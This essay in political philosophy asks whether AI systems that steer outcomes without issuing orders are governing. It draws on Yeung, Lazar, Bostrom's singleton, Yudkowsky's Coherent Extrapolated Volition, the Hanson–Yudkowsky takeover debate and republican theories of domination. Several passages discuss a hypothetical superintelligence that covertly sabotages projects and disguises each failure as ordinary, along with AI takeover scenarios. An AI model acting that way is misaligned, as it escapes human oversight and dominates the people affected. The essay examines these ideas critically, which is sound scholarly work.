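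The legal scholar Karen Yeung (2016), in *‘Hypernudge’*, compares a speed hump with Google Maps. Drivers can disregard either one, by taking the hump at full speed and putting up with the jolt or by ignoring the directions. But the hump is fixed and slows down ambulances along with everyone else, whereas Google Maps calculates a new route from live position and traffic data when a driver misses a turning. Yeung calls this kind of continually updated, personalised nudge a hypernudge. It responds to what each person does and to trends across the population, and a single one can affect millions of people at once.

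The difference also helps to show what is doing the steering. If drivers avoid the speed hump by switching to the next street, the council can respond by building another hump there. The council is therefore steering, and the hump is its tool. Google Maps makes its own corrections, so it is itself steering.

The driver, however, chose the destination. Drivers would have more reason to object if the program secretly preferred routes that passed a sponsor's restaurants. Yeung is chiefly worried about targets of this kind, which serve the company that designs the choices. Search engine users can look through hundreds of thousands of results, but they seldom go beyond the first page or two. According to Yeung, Google orders the results in ways that promote the use of its own applications and so raise the value of its advertising space.

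Yeung treats hypernudging as a form of regulation. This is hard to reconcile with the definition she takes from another legal scholar, Julia Black, under which regulation is an organised attempt to manage risks or behaviour in pursuit of "a publicly stated objective". A company that secretly slants its answers has stated no such objective, so under Black's definition it is steering people without regulating them.

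Announcing the objective would help only partly. Yeung imagines a sign at the cafeteria entrance explaining that the healthier food is at the front and why. The sign might answer the charge of manipulation, particularly if customers can eat elsewhere, but it would probably also make the nudge less effective. She adds that hardly anyone reads the terms and conditions of digital services, so a notice there wouldn't inform people as the sign would. If the advice system printed "these answers favour short journeys" above every reply, planners could at least allow for that bias.

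### Governing without orders

Lazar studies what he calls algorithmic intermediaries, the systems people now use to deal with one another, such as social networks, online marketplaces, search engines and chatbots. He suggests that laws shape social life from outside, as banks shape a river's flow, while intermediaries shape it from within, more like the bonds between water molecules. Iago, who ruins Othello's marriage by carrying lies between people who trust him, is a human example of an intermediary. Software can mediate between billions of people and adapt to each of them.

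The advice system is an intermediary for only some of its users. It passes on residents' views to a councillor who reads its summary of their objections. A planner who asks it which sites to survey uses it as an analytical tool, and Lazar leaves such tools out of his account. Yet the survey list may change the location of more homes than the summary does, so a theory of intermediaries covers only part of how an AI could steer a city.

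An intermediary can also remove options. In Meta's virtual world Horizons, the software makes groping impossible by keeping a space around each user's character, so Meta didn't have to tell users that groping was forbidden. Lazar extends this example by imagining a city called Pre-Emptopolis, where people spend most of their lives online and the software prevents every theft, assault and forbidden message. The city needs no law, coercion or obedience, because nobody can disobey. Lazar argues that the designers still need some right to decide what everyone else can do. He therefore defines governing as settling on, implementing and, if necessary, enforcing the norms that constitute an institution or community. On this definition, someone can govern people without addressing them.

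In *Just Governance and the Right to the Algorithmic City* (2023), a reply to an earlier version of Lazar's lectures, Renée Jørgensen says that perhaps one of the lectures' most important insights is that designing such systems is governance, and so has to meet the standards of just governance. Lazar is surely right that the designers of Pre-Emptopolis owe its residents a justification, but it doesn't follow that we should use the same word for what they do and for what a parliament does. Someone who receives an order knows it exists and usually knows who gave it, whereas a resident of Pre-Emptopolis whose message never arrives may blame a bad connection. The narrower meaning of "governing" marks this difference, and we can still demand a justification for steering that isn't governing.

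That demand covers more than results, since Lazar asks what power is for, how those who hold it use it, and who has the right to hold it. His example is Facebook's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about what people may post. The board's rulings often seem reasonable and its procedures careful, but he thinks it lacks the authority to govern because it was Facebook that decided to create it. The same objection would apply to a housing adviser, even one with an excellent target.

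Lazar also thinks that chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT already govern their users. Developers train them on written principles that overlap and conflict, and the model mostly interprets these itself, so it partly determines what users can do. He holds that an AI exercises power itself, and isn't merely a tool for its makers' power, when its decisions materially affect people in ways that its makers could not foresee and control in advance. This doesn't make the AI morally responsible. On the narrower meaning of governing, a chatbot comes close to governing a user when it refuses a request and cites a rule, but it only steers the user when it quietly gives a worse answer.

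### Bostrom's hidden machine

Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, uses "singleton" for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. The agency could prevent any threat to its existence and supremacy, and control the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory. A world government is one possible singleton, but it wouldn't qualify if independent space colonies lay within reach of Earth.

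Bostrom gives varied examples of a singleton, including a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship and a superintelligent machine too powerful for anyone to threaten or thwart. Another is a moral code that requires followers to favour one another. Once enough people have adopted the code and can tell who else has, even a sceptic benefits from joining, and the code may spread to everyone. Bostrom counts it as a singleton if it is prescriptive enough to coordinate behaviour across the world. He would also count a world in which all advanced cultures had arrived at the same basic values.

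All of these could solve global coordination problems, such as an arms race that leaves every side worse off. But if a singleton goes bad, the whole civilisation goes bad with it. When one state among many fails, its people can emigrate and its neighbours can overtake it or set a better example, but a bad singleton would have no neighbours. Bostrom thought that a singleton would more likely than not form eventually, and that it might then last for ever.

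The moral code governs even though no person or machine issues its rules. Everyone knows the rules, and they are supposed to bind everyone. Bostrom's most elusive example is close to the opposite, a superintelligence that is "virtually undetectable in the day-to-day dealings" of the people living under it and merely enforces certain background conditions, perhaps to guarantee security.

Bostrom also mentions "minimal governmental tasks", which suggests that this machine governs. But it could stop people from building weapons capable of killing millions without governing anyone. Instead of announcing a ban and punishing offenders, it could make every such project fail, by contaminating a sample in one laboratory and getting a grant cancelled in another. Engineers would conclude that such weapons are extremely hard to make. The machine would be steering the world and would completely control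 one part of it, but it would not be governing, because it would not have given anyone a rule. It would also have the power to tax, even if it never taxed anyone.

Bostrom's description also fits a milder case, in which people know all about the machine, and might have approved its rules in a referendum, but seldom notice it, much as they seldom think about their constitution. The machine would then be governing them. So whether a machine counts as governing or merely steering can depend on whether people know its rules, even if it blocks the same weapons by the same means.

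### Six test cases

The table applies the definitions to the hidden version of Bostrom's machine and to five more familiar cases.

| Case | Does it issue directives? | Do people know of it? | Can they refuse? | If circumstances changed, would the outcome still follow its target? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dictator | Yes | Yes | Yes, at the risk of punishment | Yes, while officials obey |
| Central bank | To commercial banks, but not to households | Yes | Households can decline to borrow, but can't escape the effects of interest rates | Usually, because the bank adjusts its rates |
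| Search ranking | No | They know that it exists, but not how it works | Searchers can; listed businesses mostly can't | Yes, if the company keeps adjusting it |
| Market | No | Yes | They can refuse a trade, but not the going price | Disputed, since it may have no target |
| Law of nature | No | Sometimes | No | It has no target |
| Bostrom's hidden machine | No | No | No | Yes |

The dictator both governs and steers, and a law of nature does neither. The hidden machine looks like a law of nature to the people living under it, because it gives no orders and they can't refuse it. The two differ in the last column. If engineers find a new route to the forbidden weapon, the machine will shift to block it, whereas a law of nature will not. The engineers might become suspicious if several unrelated routes failed one after another, though a sufficiently capable machine could give each failure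 an ordinary explanation.

A central bank governs commercial banks, which have to follow its rules, but it steers households. It may raise interest rates so that people will spend less. A couple who then put off buying a house because mortgages have become expensive haven't obeyed anybody. Search rankings also affect searchers and businesses differently. A searcher can scroll down or use another search engine, while a business that drops off the first page can't refuse its new position. Lazar notes that such algorithms can determine whether a business succeeds or fails.

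The market is the most disputed case. Prices rise when goods are short and bring in new supply, which looks like a correction towards a target. But every buyer and seller has a different aim, and nobody set one for the market as a whole. An economist might answer that markets reliably move goods towards the people who will pay most for them. Someone could write down that ordering in advance and test it, so some markets do seem to steer, though it would be hard to name anyone responsible for where they steer.

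### Looking for someone who decided

These distinctions affect who has to answer for an outcome, because courts often begin by asking whether anyone made a decision. In 2014 an Australian taxpayer, Joseph Pintarich, owed about A$821,000 in tax and A$335,000 in interest, and asked the tax office to waive the interest. An official typed some details into a computer template, which generated a letter saying the office agreed to accept A$839,115.43 as a payout figure that included interest. The official didn't read the letter before it went out. Relying on the letter, Pintarich borrowed the money from his bank and paid on time. The tax office later told him it had sent the letter in error, and refused to waive most of the interest.

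In the Federal Court of Australia's *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), two of the three judges accepted that the letter, on its natural reading, waived most of the interest. They still ruled against Pintarich, because a decision required "both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an objective manifestation", and no official had reached the conclusion that the letter manifested. Justice Kerr, dissenting, wrote that the usual picture of a decision might be "rapidly becoming an artefact of the past", since automated systems already made decisions in bulk. He would have asked whether the letter arose from the agency's normal practices and whether outsiders would take it for a decision.

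The template produced a mistake and was not steering towards anything, but the majority's reasoning shows why steering might be hard to challenge. In the city, a planner or a councillor reached a conclusion about each housing scheme. The residents want to complain about the city as a whole moving to the stations, but nobody concluded that it should.

The European Union's highest court has ruled that a company can make a decision about someone even when another company takes the final step. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a lender had turned down a woman, known as OQ, after the German credit agency SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA for the data behind it. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but kept the details as a trade secret and said that its clients made the actual decisions. The court held that producing a score is itself a decision if the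 lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. The judges reasoned that the law would otherwise leave a gap, because SCHUFA would owe people no explanation if it had decided nothing, and the bank couldn't explain a score it hadn't calculated.

The company behind the advice system might also say that its clients make the decisions, but this ruling weakens that defence. The ruling would probably still not help the residents. It concerns a score that largely settles one person's application, whereas a planner may give only a little weight to any single answer from the advice system. It also rests on data protection law, which protects people against automated decisions based on their personal data, and a survey list need not contain any personal data.

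*Chapter 5*, a report published by the Parliament of Australia, counts software as automated decision-making if it recommends a decision to an official or guides the official through the facts. The Office of Parliamentary Counsel's *Instructor Guidance Note—Automated decision making* (2026) requires express authority in legislation where a system itself makes an administrative decision. The city's adviser would meet *Chapter 5*'s description, but it could operate for decades without making an administrative decision.

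Courts and legislators could instead ask who was able to change the target. Lazar gives a reason to think this would work, which is that nobody can change a language or a custom at will, but the people who run an algorithm can alter it. Mark Zuckerberg did so when he had Facebook's News Feed changed to reduce the spread of polarising political posts. In the city, the company would have to answer for the ranking, even if none of its staff had ever thought about where the homes would go. Not understanding its own system would hardly excuse the company, since it chose to use it. But this approach requires that somebody can still change the target. Under Bostrom's hidden machine, nobody could, and the people affected would not know that they had a complaint.

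## The proposal for a benevolent AI that only sets background conditions

Some people have hoped for a machine similar to Bostrom's hidden one, as long as it took its target from the people living under it. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) describes a superintelligent AI that would protect humanity and improve the conditions of life without running anyone's life. The essay explains what such a system should aim for but not how to build one, which Yudkowsky considered the harder problem.

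Yudkowsky starts with a man called Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is in it. The diamond is actually in box B. Yudkowsky says that Fred's *volition* is therefore for box B, since he would choose it if he knew the facts. *Extrapolated* volition extends this idea to what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more the people they wished they were, and had grown up further together. The AI would estimate this for everyone alive and act where the results were *coherent*, meaning that people's extrapolated wishes strongly agreed. A simple majority would not settle the matter, because a strong and settled preference among 10 per cent of humanity could offset a weak and confused one among 60 per cent.

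Yudkowsky lists "optimization pressures applied" among the influences the system would exert in pursuit of these shared goals. He denies that this would make it a god. Its goals would come from human beings, and someone who disagreed with it would have no duty to change their mind. He is denying its authority but not its strength, since he also says that a process like this could "tear apart a god like tinfoil".

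### A few rules instead of a plan for every life

Yudkowsky guessed that people would want the system to choose a small set of *background rules* and leave the details of their lives alone. These rules would work like laws of nature rather than legislation. His example of a rule we already live under, and one he would like to reverse, is that people grow old, weaken and die. The rules should be few enough for anyone to learn, and people should be able to understand them and use them for their own purposes.

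In the city, a system of this kind wouldn't bias anyone's answers. It might provide trains so fast that every journey took ten minutes, and then let people build housing wherever they liked.

*Free to Optimize* (Yudkowsky, 2009) explains why people might prefer this to more attentive help. Yudkowsky had long been puzzled that judges follow precedent, since later judges ought to know more than earlier ones. He then learned that precedent is usually justified because it makes the law predictable, which lets people sign contracts and make plans. On this view, the law has to provide stable surroundings in which people can improve their own futures, but it doesn't have to make the world perfect.

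The essay's main example is about money. Suppose an AI wants you to have at least $1,000,000. It correctly predicts that you will earn $999,750, so it gives you $250. You appear to have made almost all the money yourself, but if the AI had predicted that you would do nothing, it would have given you the full million. Now suppose a different AI gives you a million dollars whatever you do. The results are:

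topping up: final sum = $1,000,000 or your earnings, whichever is larger

flat gift: final sum = $1,000,000 + your earnings

The flat gift is 4,000 times as large as the $250, yet it leaves you with more control over your life, because every dollar you earn still makes you a dollar richer. With the AI that tops up your earnings, the first million dollars you earn doesn't change how much you end up with. Yudkowsky thinks people want "not to be optimized too hard by an outside agent", and that a benevolent AI would have to respect that.

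His tentative solution is stable rules. People pray to gods in the hope of an exception, but they don't expect exceptions from gravity, so they learn how it works and design aeroplanes accordingly.

A commenter doubted that improved rules could be so simple. Gravity acts on mass, which is easy to specify, but the rules people would most like to add involve complicated human concepts. A rule that nobody can torture anyone, for example, would need an intelligent system that could recognise torture in all its forms. Someone replied in the same discussion that people can predict judges quite well, even though judges' work is complex, because people and judges reason in similar ways. This is a fair point about human judges, but the same person accepted that a world with meddlers cleverer than humans would be less predictable. Living under a rule against torture might therefore feel more like being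 watched closely by a court than being subject to gravity.

### Preventing and directing

Yudkowsky also proposed that the system should need little agreement among people's extrapolated wishes to rule out a narrow range of possible futures, but a great deal to steer humanity into one. His reason is that estimates of what people would want become less trustworthy the further they depart from what people think now. Suppose there is an 80 per cent chance that our distant descendants will place a huge value on cheesecake, for reasons we can't understand. He says this may not justify filling everyone's life with cheesecake today, but it probably does justify stopping people from destroying the cheesecakes we have.

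The measure in bits shows how big the difference can be. If there are 1,024 possible futures, all equally likely by default, then:

excluding one future = −log₂ (1,023/1,024) ≈ 0.0014 bits

selecting one future = −log₂ (1/1,024) = 10 bits

Selecting a single future takes about 7,000 times as much optimisation as excluding one, so it seems reasonable to ask for much more agreement before allowing an AI to select one.

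However, small exclusions add up. If the system excludes these futures one after another, the first exclusion takes 0.0014 bits and the last, which leaves one future out of two, takes a whole bit. The total is 10 bits, the same as if the system had selected the remaining future at the start. A system that needed only slight agreement for each exclusion could therefore end up directing humanity without meeting the higher standard. To prevent this, someone would have to add up the exclusions, but Yudkowsky's rule depends only on how narrow each slice is.

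The calculation also assumes that the excluded future was unlikely to begin with, but ageing occurs in almost every future we would expect by default. If only one future in 1,024 is free of it, abolishing ageing takes the full 10 bits, even though it sounds like prevention. Changing a background rule can therefore be a very strong form of steering, even when it interferes little with daily life.

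Before he finished the essay, Yudkowsky demoted the background rules and the preference for prevention to optional extras. He distinguished the *initial dynamic*, the procedure that programmers would write, from a "Nice Place to Live", the world that might result. The initial dynamic only has to work out what humanity would want, and it can then rewrite or replace itself to match. The rules and the preference were his guesses, and programmers who built them in might make them hard to remove. He worried especially that a permanent need for broad agreement would leave humanity stuck with a poor first design.

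The essay's picture of an AI that only sets background conditions is therefore a forecast of what people would choose, and the initial dynamic does not guarantee it. If humanity's extrapolated wishes were for a detailed plan for every life, the system would draw one up.

Yudkowsky took the same position four years later in *What I Think, If Not Why* (Yudkowsky, 2008). He imagines a system that sets up a world with better rules, fades into the background, "silent as the laws of Nature once were", and finally vanishes when people no longer need it. This appeals to him because his most painful memories are of people who thought they knew better than he did and acted on his behalf. But he believes he must not program this outcome in, since the system is supposed to serve everybody's wishes and not his own.

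### Hanson's objection to the takeover

Such a system would first have to become more powerful than anyone who might object to it. The economist Robin Hanson argued with Yudkowsky about this in late 2008, on the blog Overcoming Bias. *Total Tech Wars* (Hanson, 2008) responds to a scenario in which the first state to run human researchers as software uses a one-day lead to leave everyone else far behind. Hanson agrees that new technologies produce winners and losers. But he says that people can describe any new technology as a war, and that a total war exists as soon as a substantial group believes it does. If one side decides that its rival will accept only total victory, it stops cooperating and puts everything into the fight, which may force the rival to do the same.

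Hanson thought this was a mistake. Most conflicts in our society take place within a system of peace and property, where the winners rarely do the losers much harm. He wanted companies with powerful new technology to pursue profits and come to depend on one another, as companies do now.

Yudkowsky answered that beliefs matter only if technology develops in a certain way. If progress is smooth, nobody can take over, regardless of what people believe. If it is fairly steep, a group that refuses to share its discoveries may pull ahead, so mutual suspicion can bring about the outcome people fear. But there may also be cliffs, where one more discovery lets a group take over the world, even if everyone had shared all their discoveries until then. Yudkowsky thought AI had cliffs. Hanson found this hard to believe, mainly because it required an AI to improve far faster than any earlier trend, perhaps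 doubling its abilities in an hour.

*Singletons Rule OK* (Yudkowsky, 2008) argues that a world without a singleton could be much worse than a world with a good one. Rival powers would waste enormous resources on attack and defence, and would race to seize the rest of the universe. Someone with enough computing power could also create conscious minds and torture them in private. To prevent this, a civilisation needs a way to limit what people do with their computers everywhere. When a commenter suggested that a hundred concerned neighbours could aim giant lasers at the torturer and make him stop, Yudkowsky asked how they would know what he was doing.

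Hanson conceded that people might well want a singleton if they could choose the kind, and that he might join Yudkowsky's coalition if he accepted Yudkowsky's assumptions. But he said that announcing a plan for your AI to take over the world sounds like a declaration of total war on everybody else. Yudkowsky replied that he cooperated with the world whenever he went to the supermarket, and that his project had yet to stab anyone. Hanson pointed out that a person who steps on an ant isn't trying very hard either, though it might look like total war to the ant.

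In the comments on *What I Think, If Not Why*, Hanson added that even an AI built to follow a fair procedure would serve its maker's "love", and that many people would see the attempt to put it in charge as an act of war. Yudkowsky compared himself to someone who divides a pie equally. Such a person also acts on his own values, but is not on the same moral level as someone who takes the whole pie.

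This is a good answer to the charge of selfishness, but it doesn't show that he had any right to cut the pie, particularly if others at the table wanted to do it themselves. The quality of the final world doesn't answer Hanson's complaint either, which is about how we would get there. Hanson was also right that the plan could do harm by failing. If taking over the world proved difficult for an AI, a group that announced it would try might start a serious conflict for nothing.

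### Unfree without interference

Even if the takeover harmed nobody and the system then kept to a few excellent rules, the philosopher Philip Pettit's account of freedom implies that people would still be unfree. Pettit belongs to the republican tradition of political thought, which holds that freedom is the absence of *domination*. He defines dominating others as a matter of degree: you dominate them to the extent that you can interfere arbitrarily in choices they are in a position to make. Interference is arbitrary if nothing forces you to respect their interests as they themselves see them. A horse may wander where it likes while its rider holds the reins loosely, but it isn't free, because the rider can pull on the reins at any time.

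Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, applies this account to a benevolent superintelligence. For a system that only sets background conditions, his argument runs as follows:

1. An agent with an unchecked capacity to interfere in people's choices makes them unfree, even if it never uses that capacity.
2. An AI powerful enough to set the background conditions of life would have an unchecked capacity to interfere in everyone's choices.
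3. Therefore, everyone living under such an AI would be unfree, even if it never interfered.

The first premise is controversial because many people think freedom only means that nobody is stopping you. *Digital Domination* (2025), a paper on republican liberty and AI, quotes Pettit's answer that open doors aren't enough and there must also be "no doorkeeper who can close a door". Sparrow adds that many women and many employees know what it is like when someone can make trouble for them at will. They try to guess what that person wants and are careful not to annoy them, even when that person does nothing.

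But that harm depends on people knowing about the doorkeeper. People who had never heard of the hidden machine would have no reason to flatter it. A republican has to say that they are unfree anyway, simply because their choices depend on its permission. A critic could reply that this may bother them less than a moody boss would, and it is fair to ask why an undetected and unused power should matter so much. The best answer is probably that people who plan their lives around open doors have an interest in those doors staying open, even if they don't know about the doorkeeper.

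Republicans are still debating what is wrong with being in someone's power. In *Domination and Subordination*, Pettit (2026) discusses a critic who would replace non-domination with non-subordination, which means having no other individual as your master. An AI that issued no orders and claimed no authority might do better by the critic's standard, but it would still fail Pettit's, which requires people to be independent of anyone else's will.

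Writers with different concerns support the second premise. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) considers it plausible that a sufficiently intelligent system could dominate humanity if it wanted to. Sparrow observes that this is why people try to make AI friendly. If we could easily stop a superintelligence, its attitude to us would matter much less.

Yudkowsky's comparison with nature suggests a way to resist the second premise. Ageing restricts everyone, but it doesn't dominate us, because nobody is in a position to decide who ages. If the AI fixed its rules and could never alter them, people might live with them as they live with gravity. But Yudkowsky wanted the system to be able to change its rules when it predicted distress: "if we predictably scream later, the rules change now." People would then depend on the system's predictions and on how it used this power. The designers could remove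 the power only by giving up the means of correcting their mistakes. Sparrow similarly argues that fixing an AI's desires for ever might stop it from turning against us, but would also preserve any error in its idea of what is good for us.

One could also deny that an optimisation process has a will of its own, in which case the people who design it may be the ones who dominate. *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (2025) gives the example of a self-driving car that will not exceed a certain speed. The car makes you slow down without commanding you to. The paper argues that the AI is then only a means of coercion, and that the primary coercers, if there are any, are the people who decide how to align it.

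Yudkowsky tried to keep the designers' influence very small. If their first attempt produced a bad result, he would allow them about three tries in total, which he equates to 1.6 bits of influence over the future (the base-2 logarithm of three). But this figure covers only the choice between finished designs. The designers would also have to define what it means for someone to have "known more" and decide whose wishes to include. Yudkowsky concedes that such choices could make a huge difference to humanity's future.

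### Do people's own wishes keep the system in check?

Yudkowsky's most natural reply to the domination objection is that the system would do what people want. Pettit's definition gives this reply some support, since interference that has to follow people's interests isn't arbitrary. For example, the laws of a good democracy restrict citizens without dominating them.

But Pettit requires the system to follow people's interests according to their own judgement, and he thinks people need an effective way to contest its decisions. Extrapolated volition follows the judgement they would have after much improvement. Suppose the residents of the city vote against tall blocks, and the AI allows them anyway because it calculates that thirty years of reflection would change the residents' minds. The AI might be right, but the residents would have no effective way to contest its decision.

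Yudkowsky did not want to provide such a means. He thought it would be silly for people to argue with their own extrapolated volition. He also guessed that a system that debated with people, or even showed them its reasoning, would harm them by discouraging them from developing their own ideas. He wrote that humanity needs a system that will "shut up and help". He was much stricter about human helpers. He held that if Fred has heard a friend's argument and still disagrees, the friend should accept Fred's decision, because people are bad at guessing what others would want and too eager to interfere. A superintelligence might guess much better and so make fewer mistakes, but Fred would still have no power to correct them.

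The recent debate about AI advisers centres on a similar gap between good design and real control. In *Assessing the Risk of Domination and Depoliticized Aspiration with Personalized AI Advisors*, Lang (2025) answers the charge that his proposal neglects the danger of powerful parties using such advisers to manipulate people. He says his blueprint, if honoured, should rule out interference by third parties, but a republican would want to know who could make the company honour it.

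An individual might also lose out to everyone else. One of Yudkowsky's correspondents, a libertarian, worried that the system could coerce people in the name of an imaginary majority. Yudkowsky admitted that 80 per cent of humanity might vote to exclude the other 20 per cent. He refused to add a bill of rights because he expected to get at least three out of ten rights wrong, and because he thought that programmers who wrote one would be taking over the world. He argued for starting with a collective decision because it could later hand power to individuals, while a system that began with individuals could never return to a collective decision. This is a sensible reason for caution, but it offers little to someone in the 20 per cent.

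Yudkowsky expected people to eventually take direct control by voting, once their decisions had become wise enough to match their volitions. If the system then had to obey the votes, the votes would check its power. Until then, the system would judge whether people were ready.

### A judge who can refuse

As a further safeguard, Yudkowsky suggested that the programmers might appoint a Last Judge, someone tolerant and broad-minded who would look at a forecast of the outcome and answer yes or no before the system started. He wasn't sure the finished theory would need one, and he saw a serious difficulty in that a judge from our own time might reject a good future because it was shocking. An American of 1800 would be horrified by parts of the America of 2000, and even most abolitionists would have recoiled from interracial marriage.

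The judge would provide some check, since a refusal would prevent everything that followed. But one person would decide for billions, and nobody could reverse an approval. Yudkowsky accepts that at some point the programmers must start the AI irrevocably. Until then, he writes, "Steering wheels are forbidden; off switches are not." Pettit asks for control that people share and continue to have, which a single decision at the start can't provide.

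Keeping the judge in office permanently would create a different master. *Misalignment or misuse?* argues that a few people in control of an AI capable of dominating humanity would have more concentrated power than anyone has ever had, and that probably no human can be trusted with it. People generally would have to hold the power to refuse and be able to use it competently.

Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, tests the idea of a superintelligence with limited authority to govern against six requirements and finds structural failures in four of them. Better institutions might limit its scope and make the arrangement more resilient, but Rost thinks that non-domination, and the need to justify power in terms that citizens can understand, call for new political theory. To contest a decision, people have to be able to tell when it is arbitrary. They may not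 understand a superintelligence well enough to do this, and a legal power to overrule it would then be of little use. Courts, regulators and voters might also fail as checks at the same time, since they would all rely on the same limited ability to see what the system was doing.

### A system that dissolves itself

In Yudkowsky's picture, the system eventually disappears, along with its power over people. A commenter on *Singletons Rule OK* considered this an important advantage, because a singleton can dissolve itself, but nobody can recall self-replicating colonists once they have set out across the galaxy.

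This reply works best for changes that last without supervision. An AI could teach doctors how to halt ageing and then shut down, and people would keep the treatment without anyone ruling them. The reply works badly for prevention. If the system had been stopping people from building weapons that could kill millions, or from torturing minds in secret, the danger would return when it left, unless people had learned to deal with it themselves. Since Yudkowsky wanted a singleton largely to prevent such things, the system might have to stay for a very long time. It would also decide for itself when people no longer needed it, so even if it sincerely intended to leave, they would be in its power until it did.

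### Might the loss of freedom be worth it?

In *Freedom, AI and God*, Luck (2024) grants that a friendly superintelligence would dominate us and asks whether that would be so bad. He points out that Sparrow's reasoning applies equally to God. An all-powerful and perfectly good being could interfere in anyone's choices, and nobody could overthrow it. Anyone who accepts Sparrow's argument should therefore hope that God doesn't exist, even if they believe God is good. Many people would find this conclusion hard to accept, though a committed republican could accept it.

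Luck's other example is more persuasive. He imagines humanity becoming so decadent and fearful that it decides to attack every alien civilisation that might threaten its luxuries. A friendly AI that can't act against human interests lets the attack go ahead, while one that is able to intervene stops it. Luck prefers the future with the intervention, although humanity is less free there. He concludes that we should want *optimal* rather than maximal freedom, meaning as much freedom as is compatible with someone stepping in for the right reasons.

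This shows that freedom from domination isn't the only thing that matters, but it doesn't show that people would be free. It also assumes that the AI intervenes only when it should, which the people under it couldn't verify. Luck himself isn't confident that a friendly superintelligence would be the right kind of agent.

Comparing the proposal with other possible futures helps it more. Pettit allows that domination comes in degrees, and the private torturer in *Singletons Rule OK* dominates his captives as completely as anyone could. If the only alternative to a benevolent singleton were a universe full of such people, a republican might choose the singleton as the lesser evil. But this argument depends on Yudkowsky's view that no looser arrangement could protect the captives. Sparrow considers a different alternative, stopping research that might lead to a superintelligence.

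Yudkowsky now also wants people to stop, but his objection is that nobody can currently build a benevolent superintelligence, whereas Sparrow thinks we should refuse one even if someone could build it. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that a superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone on Earth, and they call for an international halt. Yudkowsky had already warned in the 2004 essay that its plans for a good outcome were worthless without solving the technical problem of giving an AI the intended goal.

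## The argument that strong steering takes outcomes out of human hands

The prediction that a superintelligence would kill everyone rests on a more general argument about steering. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares define intelligence by what it does, which is to predict the world and steer it. *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, part of the book's online supplement, compares this with defining an engine as anything that turns other kinds of energy into motion, a definition that covers both a rocket engine and a hamster's muscles, though they have little else in common. Similarly, the stock market predicts share prices and Stockfish steers chess games towards checkmate, though neither works like a brain inside.

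Their argument comes to roughly this:

1. The more capable an AI is, the more strongly it steers the world.
2. As minds become more capable, their predictions converge, but their targets do not.
3. Training does not reliably give an AI the target its developers intended.
4. Strong optimisation pressure towards a slightly wrong target ruins whatever the target leaves out.
5. Therefore, once a capable enough AI exists, outcomes stop depending on what people want, whether or not the AI ever governs anyone.

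This conclusion is weaker than a claim that humanity would go extinct, since people might live comfortably in a world whose direction no longer depended on them. In the city, new homes would keep going up near the stations even after the residents had changed their minds and voted for something else.

### Understanding and acting

*Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, a review in the American libertarian magazine Reason, argues that Yudkowsky and Soares build their conclusion into their definition of intelligence. If intelligence includes steering, every sufficiently intelligent system shapes the world by definition, so nobody has to show that it will. Yet an economist can understand a market without directing it, and Google Maps can predict how long a commute will take without being able to clear the traffic.

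The online supplement replies that good prediction takes work, some of which is steering. Someone who wants to predict how the physical world behaves may have to design an experiment, build the apparatus, and change the plan halfway through because the experiment needs stronger magnets. Even choosing what to think about next requires some strategy. The reviewer answers that this only shows a system will be worse at certain predictions if it can't act. A weather model that can run experiments will be more accurate than one that can't, but it still won't control the weather.

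The supplement's reply shows that an excellent predictor has to steer something, if only its own reasoning and its laboratory, but not that the steering will extend to housing policy. But the reviewer's description of language models as "prediction without steering" is out of date, as is the claim that the parts of an AI agent that set goals and carry out plans are conventional software, which engineers design and can read. Developers now use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for completing tasks, to train language models on coding jobs where they have to plan and act. The ability to carry out a plan is therefore partly in the model's weights, which engineers can't simply read.

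The first premise should be that a more capable system can steer more strongly than a less capable one *with the same tools and access*, since even a brilliant adviser changes little if nobody consults it.

### Why accuracy converges and targets need not

Yudkowsky and Soares base their contrast between predictions and targets on how each can be scored. Suppose an AI believes that rain is 80 per cent likely, and its developers reward it in proportion to the probability it gave to what happened. An honest forecast scores 0.68 on average (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2), while claiming certainty of rain scores 0.8, so the AI learns to be overconfident. (Yudkowsky and Soares give 0.64 for the honest forecast, which leaves out the dry days.) Developers can fix this by scoring the logarithm of the probability instead. The honest forecast then loses 0.72 bits on average and a forecast of 99 per cent loses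 1.34, while a forecast of 100 per cent loses an infinite amount on the first dry day.

Good predictors with the same information tend to agree, because there is only one world to check their forecasts against. More data and computing power may also correct an AI's mistaken predictions without anyone having to find the mistakes. The targets an AI steers towards have no such check. Two generals on opposite sides of a war can be equally skilled, and making both more skilled won't bring their aims closer together.

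The supplement supports this with a theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. Roughly, anything that pursues some outcomes over others either wastes resources or behaves as if it had a set of probabilities and a utility function. In Aesop's fable, a fox jumps for some grapes, can't reach them, and decides they are sour. Suppose he later refuses to buy them for almost nothing from a rabbit who can jump higher. Either he wasted energy by jumping or he is now missing out on grapes he wants. An efficient fox would keep his beliefs about the grapes separate from his wish to eat them. We could then test his beliefs against the grapes, but the theorem doesn't determine what he should want.

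This shows that equally capable minds can have different targets, not that they will. Two taxi drivers could use their skill to go anywhere, but both go where their passengers ask. The reviewer in *Reason* adds that markets both predict and steer, and have brought prosperity instead of catastrophe. But markets respond to what people will pay for, which ties them imperfectly to what people want. An AI's target may have no such tie unless its developers create one.

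It is also unclear what it means for a system to have a target. Katja Grace's *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022) argues that "goal-directedness" is too vague for the argument that relies on it. The reason resembles Roko's point that an agent can push towards an outcome without always acting to get the highest score. A system that always maximised its score would have a reason to control anything that gave it leverage, so a great many possible targets would bring it into conflict with people. But a system that only tends to bring about some outcome may ignore most of its opportunities to do so.

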